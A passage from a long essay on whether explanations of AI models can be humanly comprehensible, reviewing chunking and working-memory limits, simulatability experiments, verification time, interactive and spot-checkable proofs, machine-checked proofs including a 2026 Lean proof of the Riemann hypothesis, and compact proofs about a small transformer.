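One reply is to define chunks more strictly. In 2012 Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman proposed that a chunk is a unit in the most compressed description of the material. They asked people to remember lists of digits that contained regular runs, such as 2468, and found that memory depended on the number of runs rather than the number of digits, with a limit of about three or four runs. Mathy and Feldman calculated that this equals about seven digits in a list with a typical amount of pattern, so Miller and Cowan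 could both be right.

Under this definition, a random network has no useful chunks, because its weights contain no patterns to compress. The grouping into fours produces about 333 million groups, and a person would have to learn every one. At ten seconds each, this would take more than a century without a break. The load at any one moment never exceeds four, so the obstacle is the total amount to learn, which description length measures. Mathy and Feldman's definition also makes the choice of language matter again, since the most compressed description depends on the patterns a person knows.

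Chunks that people form on the spot have their own limit. In the model of memory by Zhong and colleagues, a person can store items in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but has to open these groups one at a time to get the items back. Opening a group replaces one unit with two, and the unopened groups still take up space. A person with a capacity of four starts with two large groups, has three units after opening one of them, and reaches the limit of four after opening one of the smaller groups inside it. This structure has three levels of pairs, so it holds eight items. In general, a basic capacity of C allows 2^(C−1) items.

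Zhong and his co-authors found support for the model in single-neuron recordings from patients with epilepsy and in experiments on memory for words. But the limit of eight applies to new material that a person holds entirely in the head, not to chunks the person has already learned or groups written on paper.

Chunking hides the relations between the variables it combines, which matters for causal explanations. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients, uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads a speed from a dial has reduced three variables to one. The driver knows the current speed, but has to unpack the chunk to work out how it would change if the same journey took longer. Likewise, an explanation of a network in terms of large chunks may let the reader predict the network's outputs, but not the effect of changing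 a part inside a chunk.

### Following an explanation on paper

People can also get around the limit by breaking a problem into steps. Participants in Halford's experiment did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. But someone with a pencil can subtract the chart's 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until a single number remains, which measures the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

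Parity is a more extreme example, because the effect of changing any bit depends on all the others. The parity of 20 bits is a 20-way interaction, five times Halford's limit. But a person who keeps a running tally needs to consider only the tally and the next bit. Halford's theory allows for this. *Planning Following Stroke* explains that an estimate of a task's complexity must account for any way to split the task into simpler parts done one after another.

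The same method works for every finite computation, since engineers can build any digital circuit from operations that each take two bits and produce one. A person with enough paper and time could follow such a circuit without considering more than three bits at once.

A person can follow each step of an explanation without understanding the whole. *Draft/WIP*, an online post about working memory and intellectual progress, suggests that people can form a new concept only if they can hold all its component concepts in mind at once. On this view, whiteboards extend the limit somewhat, but some ideas remain out of reach even for the most capable people in a field. The post presents this as a working hypothesis and describes the practical limit as unknown.

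Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 proof that every finite group of odd order is solvable is about 250 pages long. Nobody can hold it all in mind at once. Mathematicians follow it by proving intermediate results and then using each as a single statement, without revisiting its proof. Many of them would say that they understand the argument. If they are right, a person can comprehend an argument without holding all of it in mind at once.

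### When people prefer longer rules

Evidence about which rules people find convincing also complicates the psychological case for short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that a computer had learned in four domains. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the domains people preferred longer ones.

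One proposed explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Adding a condition to a rule can make the rule sound more like a reason, even though it can never make the rule cover more cases.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish this plausibility from comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a model to new cases. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but nobody would believe it. Their results therefore don't refute the assumption that a comprehensible explanation must be short. But they show that asking people which explanations they like can't establish the right threshold, because people may choose the longer rule even when it is no easier to use.

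### When a working-memory limit decides the result

An impossibility result is trivially true if the theorem fixes the unit in advance, as the limit of seven weights did, and the reader may not group units or work on paper. The same is true when the units are neurons or input features. A limit of four features would rule out any comprehensible explanation of 20-bit parity. Even with a limit of a thousand weights, the result would still be trivial for language models with billions of them.

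If the reader may form chunks and write things down, the result becomes trivially false. A complete record of the model's circuit, written as steps with two input bits and one output bit, meets the limit because the reader never has to attend to more than three bits at once. The record is also faithful to the model's outputs and correctly predicts the effect of changing any internal bit. But nobody would call it comprehensible, because it could have trillions of steps.

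A limit on working memory can therefore contribute to a theorem only when combined with a limit on the total number of steps or chunks. Claude Shannon's counting argument about circuits shows what such a theorem might look like. Most yes-or-no functions of 40 bits need at least about 27 billion two-bit operations, and reading those operations at one per second would take about 870 years. If each step could combine seven bits in any way, most functions would still need about 3.6 billion steps, which would take more than a century to read at the same rate.

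This conclusion depends mainly on how long people live, so the dispute between Miller and Cowan hardly matters to it. The conclusion also holds for most functions, not all, and trained networks are not typical functions. A theorem about AI would have to show that a trained network has no shorter explanation made up of steps that people could learn to take.

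## Simulatability: can a person predict the model's output?

Limits on length, steps and working memory apply to the explanation itself. Researchers can also test what people can do with an explanation, usually by measuring simulatability, the degree to which a person given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. This ties the proxy for comprehension directly to human performance, but "predict" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning matters a great deal in a theorem.

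### Calculating, predicting and predicting changes

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict sense of simulatability, in which a person can calculate a model's output by hand. For a model that decides who gets a bank loan, a loan officer would take the applicant's details and the model's weights and work through every step to the decision in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that a large model can still take little work to run. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can have a million end points and reach any of them in 20 questions. On this view, no type of model is interpretable by nature, because a small neural network can be easier to run than a very deep tree.

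In forward simulation, the officer studies an explanation and then uses any method to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. In counterfactual simulation, the officer knows that the model refused an applicant and predicts whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned £5,000 more.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone can predict that a spam filter will catch a lottery scam without knowing any of its weights. Someone with a calculator can also run a model correctly without having any idea of the result until the last step.

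### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well 1,000 people recruited online could work out a model's output by hand. They analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant ran a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models took two to five numbers as input. For the regression and the network, a worksheet led participants through every multiplication and addition. Participants then had to give each model's answer for a slightly changed input, this time with no blanks for the calculation.

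| Model | Correct by hand | Correct after the input changed | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would score 50% on either task and 25% on both. For the neural network, participants did not score significantly better than guessing after a change, so running a network by hand may teach people little about how it responds to changes. But 40% of participants had got the original answer wrong, so many were probably working from a faulty calculation.

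Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs on an input. People took longer when there were more operations, and some took over 30 minutes to run the network. The abstract says that accuracy fell as operations increased, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The paper suggests that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. That figure may reflect the patience of online workers paid $3.50, some of whom might not have understood the task, more than it reflects what a person can calculate.

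Language models far exceed any such limit. In a transformer, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with a billion weights therefore needs about 2 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need 63 years for one token and about 25,000 years for a 400-token answer.

The impossibility theorem is therefore trivially true for language models if its premise is that people comprehend only what they can run by hand. The estimate depends only on the number of weights, so it's the same for a network whose billion weights are all zero. The estimate also rules out only one explanation, the weights themselves, which Suzuki and Wang's figures on reading speed already rule out.

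Lipton's wording arguably lets the person skip unnecessary steps, since it covers only the calculations "required to produce a prediction". On that reading, the network of zeros would take no work, but simulatability would depend on whether some shorter procedure gives the same outputs. Time-bounded complexity already expresses this condition as a limit on steps.

### Comprehensibility as a test score

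In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) base their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new, randomly drawn material. Participants study P only briefly and can't look at it again. The researchers record the study time separately, as "inspection time".

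In 1988, Michie called a learning program weak if its predictions improve with data, strong if it also states what it has learned in symbols, and ultra-strong if it teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong standard for AI systems that make scientific discoveries, because it makes the quality of an explanation an empirical question.

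In one experiment, 43 cognitive science students faced an invented chemistry problem. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", with two substances linked through a third. Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rule from eight examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the four-line rule that a program had learned from the same examples. The remaining 21 students, who saw the rule without first trying to find it, averaged 4.33.

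This is strong evidence that people can apply a rule they could not have discovered, although the size of the gain is uncertain. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing should have earned 2.5 points on average. The initial average was lower, possibly because some students answered "don't know", as some had in an earlier experiment by the same team. Part of the gain may come from students being more willing to answer.

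### The premise and its parameters

Muggleton and colleagues' definition suggests a general comprehensibility premise. An explanation e of a model M counts as comprehensible if

A(e; S, T, D) ≥ α

where A is the mean accuracy with which people in population S, after studying e for at most time T, predict M's outputs on inputs drawn from distribution D. The threshold is α.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this premise distinguishes the sentence describing parity from the parity table. Most adults could work out the parity of almost any 20-bit string after studying the sentence for a minute, but would be right about half the time after studying the table for a minute if they could no longer see it.

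Calling an explanation comprehensible means little until someone fixes all four parameters. In the cognitive window trials, for instance, some correct explanations did harm, but only for a very short T. The distribution also matters. If a bank approves 95% of applicants, someone who always predicts approval is right 95% of the time, but only half the time on a sample with equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

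A definition of simulatability must also specify what about the output a person has to predict. Nobody could predict a chatbot's 400-token answer word for word, and if the chatbot picks its words partly at random, even perfect knowledge of its weights wouldn't be enough. Experimenters therefore ask people to predict something coarser, such as whether the answer is yes or no. A theorem that people can't predict the exact text would be trivially true of any system that chooses at random among many wordings.

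Measures of simulatability also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Muggleton and colleagues score people's use of a program against the program itself, while the formula above uses the model as the standard. Suppose the loan model is falsely explained as "it approves everyone who earns over £30,000". People will apply this rule almost perfectly but predict the model badly. If their answers are scored against the model, a clear but false explanation fails the test of comprehensibility, although its real fault is that it isn't faithful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, accept this overlap and describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

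For a theorem, it's cleaner to score people's predictions against the explanation's output than against the model's. H is then the set of explanations people can apply accurately, F(M) is the set that agree with the model, and only an explanation in both sets lets people predict the model. Most experiments score people against the model, so their results reflect both how accurately people apply the explanation and how well it agrees with the model.

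### Experiments on prediction

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked people to predict a model's price estimates for New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's predictions. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to one of these four conditions or a fifth without a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all of them, so only the presentation differed across the four model conditions.

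After ten practice apartments, participants predicted the model's output for twelve more. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights did best. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight weights had the largest errors of any group, including those who saw no weights. The eight weights were a complete and exact explanation that fit on one screen, and a patient person with a calculator could have used them to reproduce every prediction.

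Predicting the model's output more accurately did not make people better at using the model. Participants who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's large errors on two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. In a follow-up experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. The researchers therefore suspect that the weights had distracted people from the apartments.

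Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, using one model that judged film reviews and another that judged from personal details whether someone earned over $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's outputs on new inputs.
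3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same new inputs as before.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Participants were never tested on the explained examples, so an explanation couldn't reveal the answer. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half the items, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. Participants had to answer every question.

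Without explanations, average accuracy was 63% on film reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a weighted sum of a few features, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. These were the best of 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance at the level Hase and Bansal used. In the forward test, participants saw the examples a second time along with the explanations, and no control group saw them a second time without explanations.

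Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly. Even a convincing explanation may not help a person predict the model's output. In one failure, a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason for the model's positive verdict on a film. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", and the explanation did not indicate what the model would do without "bittersweet".

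### Knowing something without predicting well

A low score doesn't prove that people have learned nothing about a model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are about 60% accurate at this task and the models nearly 90%, so participants had few useful expectations to rely on. During training, some participants saw the weight a simple linear model gave each word. In the test, with the weights hidden, they correctly predicted the model's verdict 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for participants who had never seen the weights.

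Participants also edited reviews to make the model less sure of its verdict, without changing what the reviewer thought of the hotel. In the test, people who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. They had apparently learned which words push the verdict in a given direction, but not how all the words in a review add up. A premise that requires accurate prediction would not count this partial knowledge, so an impossibility proof based on it would apply only to people's ability to predict the model's overall verdicts.

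### Language models that explain themselves

Studies of language models have so far found that explanations help people little. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, or choosing the most informative examples to ask about.

Hong and Roth tested whether an AI model's account of its own reasoning helps people predict the model's answers. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a variant of the question. They later did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation.

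With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The abstract says that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people and AI judges, but the body of the paper more accurately calls the human gains modest and uneven. People did slightly worse with explanations on one of the seven variant types. On another, which reversed an assumption in the original question, they scored only 40% even with explanations.

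Explanations seemed to help the AI judges far more. With them, a weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of this gain may come from answering more often. On questions that people also answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so these judges are poor evidence of what people would predict.

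### AI stand-ins that bypass the explanation

Human trials are expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human subjects. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that these simulators can score well while making little use of the explanation. The simulators predicted the outputs of classifiers that sorted texts into classes, such as professions or emotions. The researchers chose test items so that each classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score 50%.

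On several datasets, simulators that saw only a description of the task and the class names scored above 70%, which required them to match at least 40% of the model's errors. They could presumably do this because some texts mislead different models in the same way. Adding explanations usually changed the score only slightly.

Even the content of the explanation often made little difference to simulators' scores. For one set of biographies, one method linked dentists to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Simulators scored the same on average with both methods.

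Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" keeps the simulator from classifying the text for itself, but Poché and colleagues showed that it also rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean. They invented an explanation that only names the hidden class, for example by telling the simulator that "Class 1" goes with "surgeon". This explanation outscored every real method, even though it contains no information about how the model decides.

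These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and Poché and colleagues don't claim that the simulators ignored them completely. But even accurate predictions by an AI wouldn't be enough for a theorem about people, because they show that the explanation contains useful information, not that a person could extract it.

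### Good predictions without an explanation

People can also predict many systems well from what they already know. If a chatbot answers 90% of simple factual questions correctly, someone who knows the answers can predict its answers about 90% of the time by assuming they are correct. The sentence "it usually gives the right answer" therefore describes the chatbot's behaviour faithfully to within a 10% error. If the threshold for predictive accuracy is 90% or less, the sentence also meets the comprehensibility premise. The impossibility claim is then trivially false for this chatbot, even though the sentence doesn't explain how it works.

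Raising the accuracy threshold for comprehension doesn't help much. In a study by Slack and colleagues, participants ran decision trees correctly only 77% of the time, with the whole tree in front of them. A 99% threshold would make even these small trees count as incomprehensible, so the impossibility claim would be trivially true for them.

A better remedy is to measure the gain in accuracy over a baseline without the explanation, as Ai and colleagues did with their explanatory effect. An explanation produces no gain if it is empty or tells people only what they would have assumed anyway. The table also gives the gain as a share of the errors people made without the explanation, since someone who starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most five percentage points.

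| Experiment | Without | With | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues, chemistry rule | 25.1% | 74.9% | 66% |
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on incomes | 70.7% | 82.0% | 38% |
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on film reviews | 62.7% | 63.7% | 3% |
| Arora and colleagues, word weights | 53.1% | 54.5% | 3% |
| Hong and Roth, GPT-4's explanations | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% |

The tasks and participants differ too much for a ranking, but the chemistry rule stands out because its four lines contained everything the program had learned. The other explanations either described only part of a larger model or gave weights for far more words than anyone could remember.

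People can comprehend a system even if an explanation doesn't improve their predictions of its output. If a system always outputs zero and people already expect this, no explanation can make their predictions more accurate. Under a theorem that required an improvement, one of the simplest possible systems would count as inexplicable. The measure works better on inputs where people's initial predictions are near chance, which is why Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews and why Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the model's errors.

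Trials can only show that particular explanations didn't help, while an impossibility theorem has to cover every possible explanation. The corrected version of Rao's theorem shows that, for nearly every function of 40 bits, no text a person could read would raise their accuracy in predicting the output from 50% to 75%. But the proof's only assumption about human prediction is a limit on how much a person can read, so a premise about accuracy works only as a limit on the explanation's length.

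### Predictions and causes

Hase and Bansal value simulatability as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. But a person can predict the outputs of both parity machines without knowing which one keeps a running tally and which one uses a stored table, so predicting a model's outputs doesn't require understanding why it produces them.

Counterfactual simulation doesn't help with this, because it changes the input and leaves the internal computation alone. If two systems give the same output for every input, any explanation will score the same for both on every such test. Even a false account of the mechanism can get a perfect score. For example, someone who believes that the stored table is a running tally will predict all its outputs correctly. Hong and Roth accordingly say that their results do not show GPT-4's explanations to be faithful.

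The same measure could cover causal explanations if the test also asked people to predict the effects of changes inside the system, again using their accuracy without an explanation as the baseline. The person who mistook the table for a tally would then fail, because they would predict that changing one cell makes every output wrong. None of these experiments included such a test, so their results show only how well people predict outputs from inputs.

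## The time a person needs to check an explanation

A person who can't predict a model's output from an explanation may still be able to confirm that the output fits the explanation once they see it. Some researchers therefore use verification time as a proxy for comprehensibility. Verification time is how long a person needs to check that an explanation is correct or that it fits an output.

### Checking recommendations against rules

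In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues asked people to check the recommendations of an imaginary AI system that advised aliens on food or medicine. Each screen showed facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and participants said whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Half of the recommendations did. Because the aliens were invented, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

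The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of new concepts and how often they repeated terms. A new concept might be "windy", defined as "coughing or checking the news". In some versions they defined the concept and then used its name, and in others they wrote out the definition wherever it applied.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with two more tasks. Participants also made recommendations themselves, and judged whether the verdict on a recommendation would still hold if one of the facts were different. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds. The 2019 figures combine all three tasks.

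| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of terms | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

In every version, new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Repetition had a clear effect only in the 2018 food version. People were faster without names for concepts, though both teams had expected the names to save time. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants had to learn new definitions each time and had little chance to benefit from them. Names might well save time for people who use the same concepts for years.

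The changes had little effect on accuracy. In 2018, accuracy fell slightly with each extra line and rose slightly with each new concept in the medicine version, and in 2019 none of the changes had a significant effect. But both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded people who failed the practice questions. That left 452 of the 600 people recruited in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. The experiments therefore show how much more time people who can already do the task need for a harder explanation, but not how hard an explanation must be before people fail.

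In the study by Lage and colleagues, people took 4 to 16 seconds longer to check a recommendation than to make one. This is probably because checking meant looking up the categories of two particular items, while people making a recommendation could choose any suitable category of food or medicine.

These figures are a poor basis for a threshold because neither study tested more than ten lines. At the 2018 rate, a rule set of a million lines would take about six weeks to check, and at the 2019 rate less than two weeks. Checking time also depends on the order of the lines. A person can find any row in a sorted table for 20-bit parity in about 20 steps, so the table would count as a comprehensible explanation under a limit on the time to check one output.

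### Choosing a model by timing people

Response times can also guide the choice of a model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained hundreds of models, kept those that were accurate enough, and looked for the one that people could use fastest. They timed how long people took to predict a model's output, not to check it, and scored the model by

score = (longest time allowed) − (mean response time)

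Timing people on every model would have been impractical, so the study used a statistical method that estimates the scores of untested models from those of similar tested models and picks a promising one to test next. After ten rounds of testing with a group of machine learning researchers, response times had fallen on both data sets. The search ended with a decision tree with few nodes and short paths for classifying mushrooms, and a tree with few features for predicting incomes.

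In simulations, the model that ranked best on one common proxy, such as the number of nodes, often ranked far lower on another. A theorem that fixes one of these proxies in advance may therefore exclude models that people find easier to use than the ones it admits. The method is also limited to comparing models that someone has already trained. For a neural network, it times people on small decision trees that imitate the network near particular inputs, so the score is weak evidence of whether anyone understands the network as a whole.

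### A checker with limited steps

Computer science has a more general version of the idea, which replaces the person with a checker that can take only a limited number of steps. Let V be a procedure that takes a claim about a system and a supporting text. The premise is then that the text is comprehensible only if V can confirm the claim from it within t steps, where t is a number of steps a person could manage.

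V must meet two conditions. Completeness means that every true claim of the relevant kind has a text that V accepts. Soundness means that, whatever the text, V never accepts a false claim, or does so with only a very small probability.

The standard limit is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the claim. The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Suppose someone claims that a 600-digit number is the product of two smaller numbers. Finding the factors by trial division might take 10^300 steps, but anyone who has two 300-digit factors can multiply them by hand. That takes about 90,000 multiplications of single digits, or roughly a day at one per second, plus the additions. (A polynomial limit says how fast the work may grow, not how many steps a person can take.)

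In an interactive proof, the checker can also ask questions and toss coins. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red card and a green card that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The person hides the cards, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the cards were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the cards differ but still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

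Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs let a polynomial-time checker confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long solving it takes. These problems include deciding which player can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, provided the number of moves is at most polynomial in the board's size. The checker would be convinced that one player can force a win without having learned the winning strategy.

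### Spot checks and the PCP theorem

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, further widens the gap between checking and understanding. Anyone with a proof that a polynomial-time checker could check in full can rewrite it so that the checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts the rewritten proof of a true claim and rejects any purported proof of a false one at least half the time, so 20 independent rounds let a false claim through less than once in a million attempts.

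An ordinary proof doesn't allow this, because almost every spot check would miss a single wrong line among a million. The rewriting spreads each error over the whole text, as we can illustrate with parity. Suppose two strings of a million bits differ in one place. Comparing them at one random position will almost certainly miss the difference. Instead, we can toss a coin for each position to decide whether to include it, then compare the parity of the included bits in the two strings. The parities differ when we include the position where the strings differ, which happens half the time. The chance is still one half if the strings differ in many places, because once we have tossed for all but one of those places, the last toss decides whether the parities match.

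A simple version of the construction has three steps:

1. Replace the proof with a list of the parities of every possible selection of its bits. Changing even one bit of the proof now changes half of the list.
2. Test that the text really is such a list, or close to one. Choose two selections at random and check that their parities fit with the entry for the positions that are in exactly one of them. This takes three bits.
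3. Test that the encoded proof is valid. Combine a random selection of the conditions it must meet into a single condition, which fails half the time if any of them fails, and read the few entries needed to test it.

The list in this version is far too long, since even 20 bits have 1,048,576 selections. The theorem uses shorter codes, which make the new proof only polynomially longer than the old one.

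A model with a billion weights needs about 2 billion operations to produce one token, which would take a person 63 years by hand at one operation per second. But someone could rewrite the full record of that calculation as a spot-checkable proof that the model gives this output. The checker still has to know which model the claim is about, and reading a billion weights takes years. László Babai and colleagues showed in 1991 how to avoid this by encoding the weights in a similar way. The checker's work then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length of the calculation. For 2 billion operations, the logarithm is about 31. If the power is 3, the check takes about 30,000 steps, or a working day at one step per second. The known constructions may need a higher power and have large constants, but doubling the size of the model adds hardly any work.

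With this kind of checker, the impossibility claim is trivially false for large models if the limit is high enough to cover the constants. The rewritten record contains every step of the calculation, and a person can confirm it within the limit, even if the network's weights are random. But the person has read only a few hundred bits of what looks like noise, and has learned only that the model produced the output.

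Forbidding random spot checks leads to the opposite failure. If the person has to compare the explanation with every weight, checking a model with a billion weights takes about 32 years at one weight per second. Checking a network of that size whose weights are all zero would take just as long, even though it is easy to understand. With a limit of, say, one year, the impossibility claim is therefore trivially true of every model of this size.

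The network of zeros also shows that a person can comprehend an explanation without being able to check it. People understand many explanations that they have to take on trust.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Some mathematical proofs are too long for anyone to go through, which makes them a test of the difference between checking and understanding. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The computer worked through well over a thousand configurations of regions.

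In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof was of a new kind. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it from beginning to end and see that it holds, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, because Simon is a genius whose results have always held up. The evidence for trusting a computer is better than the evidence for trusting Simon, but Tymoczko argued that it is still empirical, and that mathematicians therefore know the theorem partly by experiment.

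Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof can be correct even if nobody can survey it. On Teller's view, a better way of checking solves the problem. Georges Gonthier provided one in 2005, with a version of the whole proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. This made the theorem more certain, but it didn't bring anyone closer to surveying all the configurations.

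### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The same situation arose on a much larger scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic using basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

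At a minute per line, a person would need 32 years without a break to read the proof. With Lean, a person only has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library confirmed this the day after the announcement. They also found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used no unproven assumptions.

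Understanding has not kept up with checking. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out and warns that the summary of them "might make zero sense". According to the article, convincing people of a result and explaining it used to be the same act, because only someone who followed a proof could check it.

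Many mathematicians see this separation as a threat. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced an AI solution to another famous problem, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint letter. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

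In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the letter. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that understanding what an AI system produces may take a "village of mathematicians".

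The Riemann proof passes every check, but the person who knows it best doesn't fully understand it. This is good evidence that verification is not sufficient for comprehension. It is not evidence that the hypothesis has no comprehensible proof, because the first proof found can be much longer than the shortest one. Techno-Science reports that researchers are already trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

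### Short proofs about a small transformer

A limit on human checking time fails in either direction, but the length of an ordinary proof, in which a checker follows every step, may still be related to understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers. Each received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

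Running such a model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs always gives an exact proof of its accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the model works. The researchers wanted to use what they knew about the model's workings to write shorter proofs that its accuracy is at least some stated value.

Their analysis showed that the model gives exponentially more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Knowing this, they could skip most of the inputs. In one proof, they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because the mathematics of attention guarantees that if the model is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also right on the more varied ones.

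They measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely if the structure used in the proof is right. For the proof that runs the model on every input, the count is about 2^30, or 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The table shows five of their 102 proof strategies, with length measured by the number of calculations.

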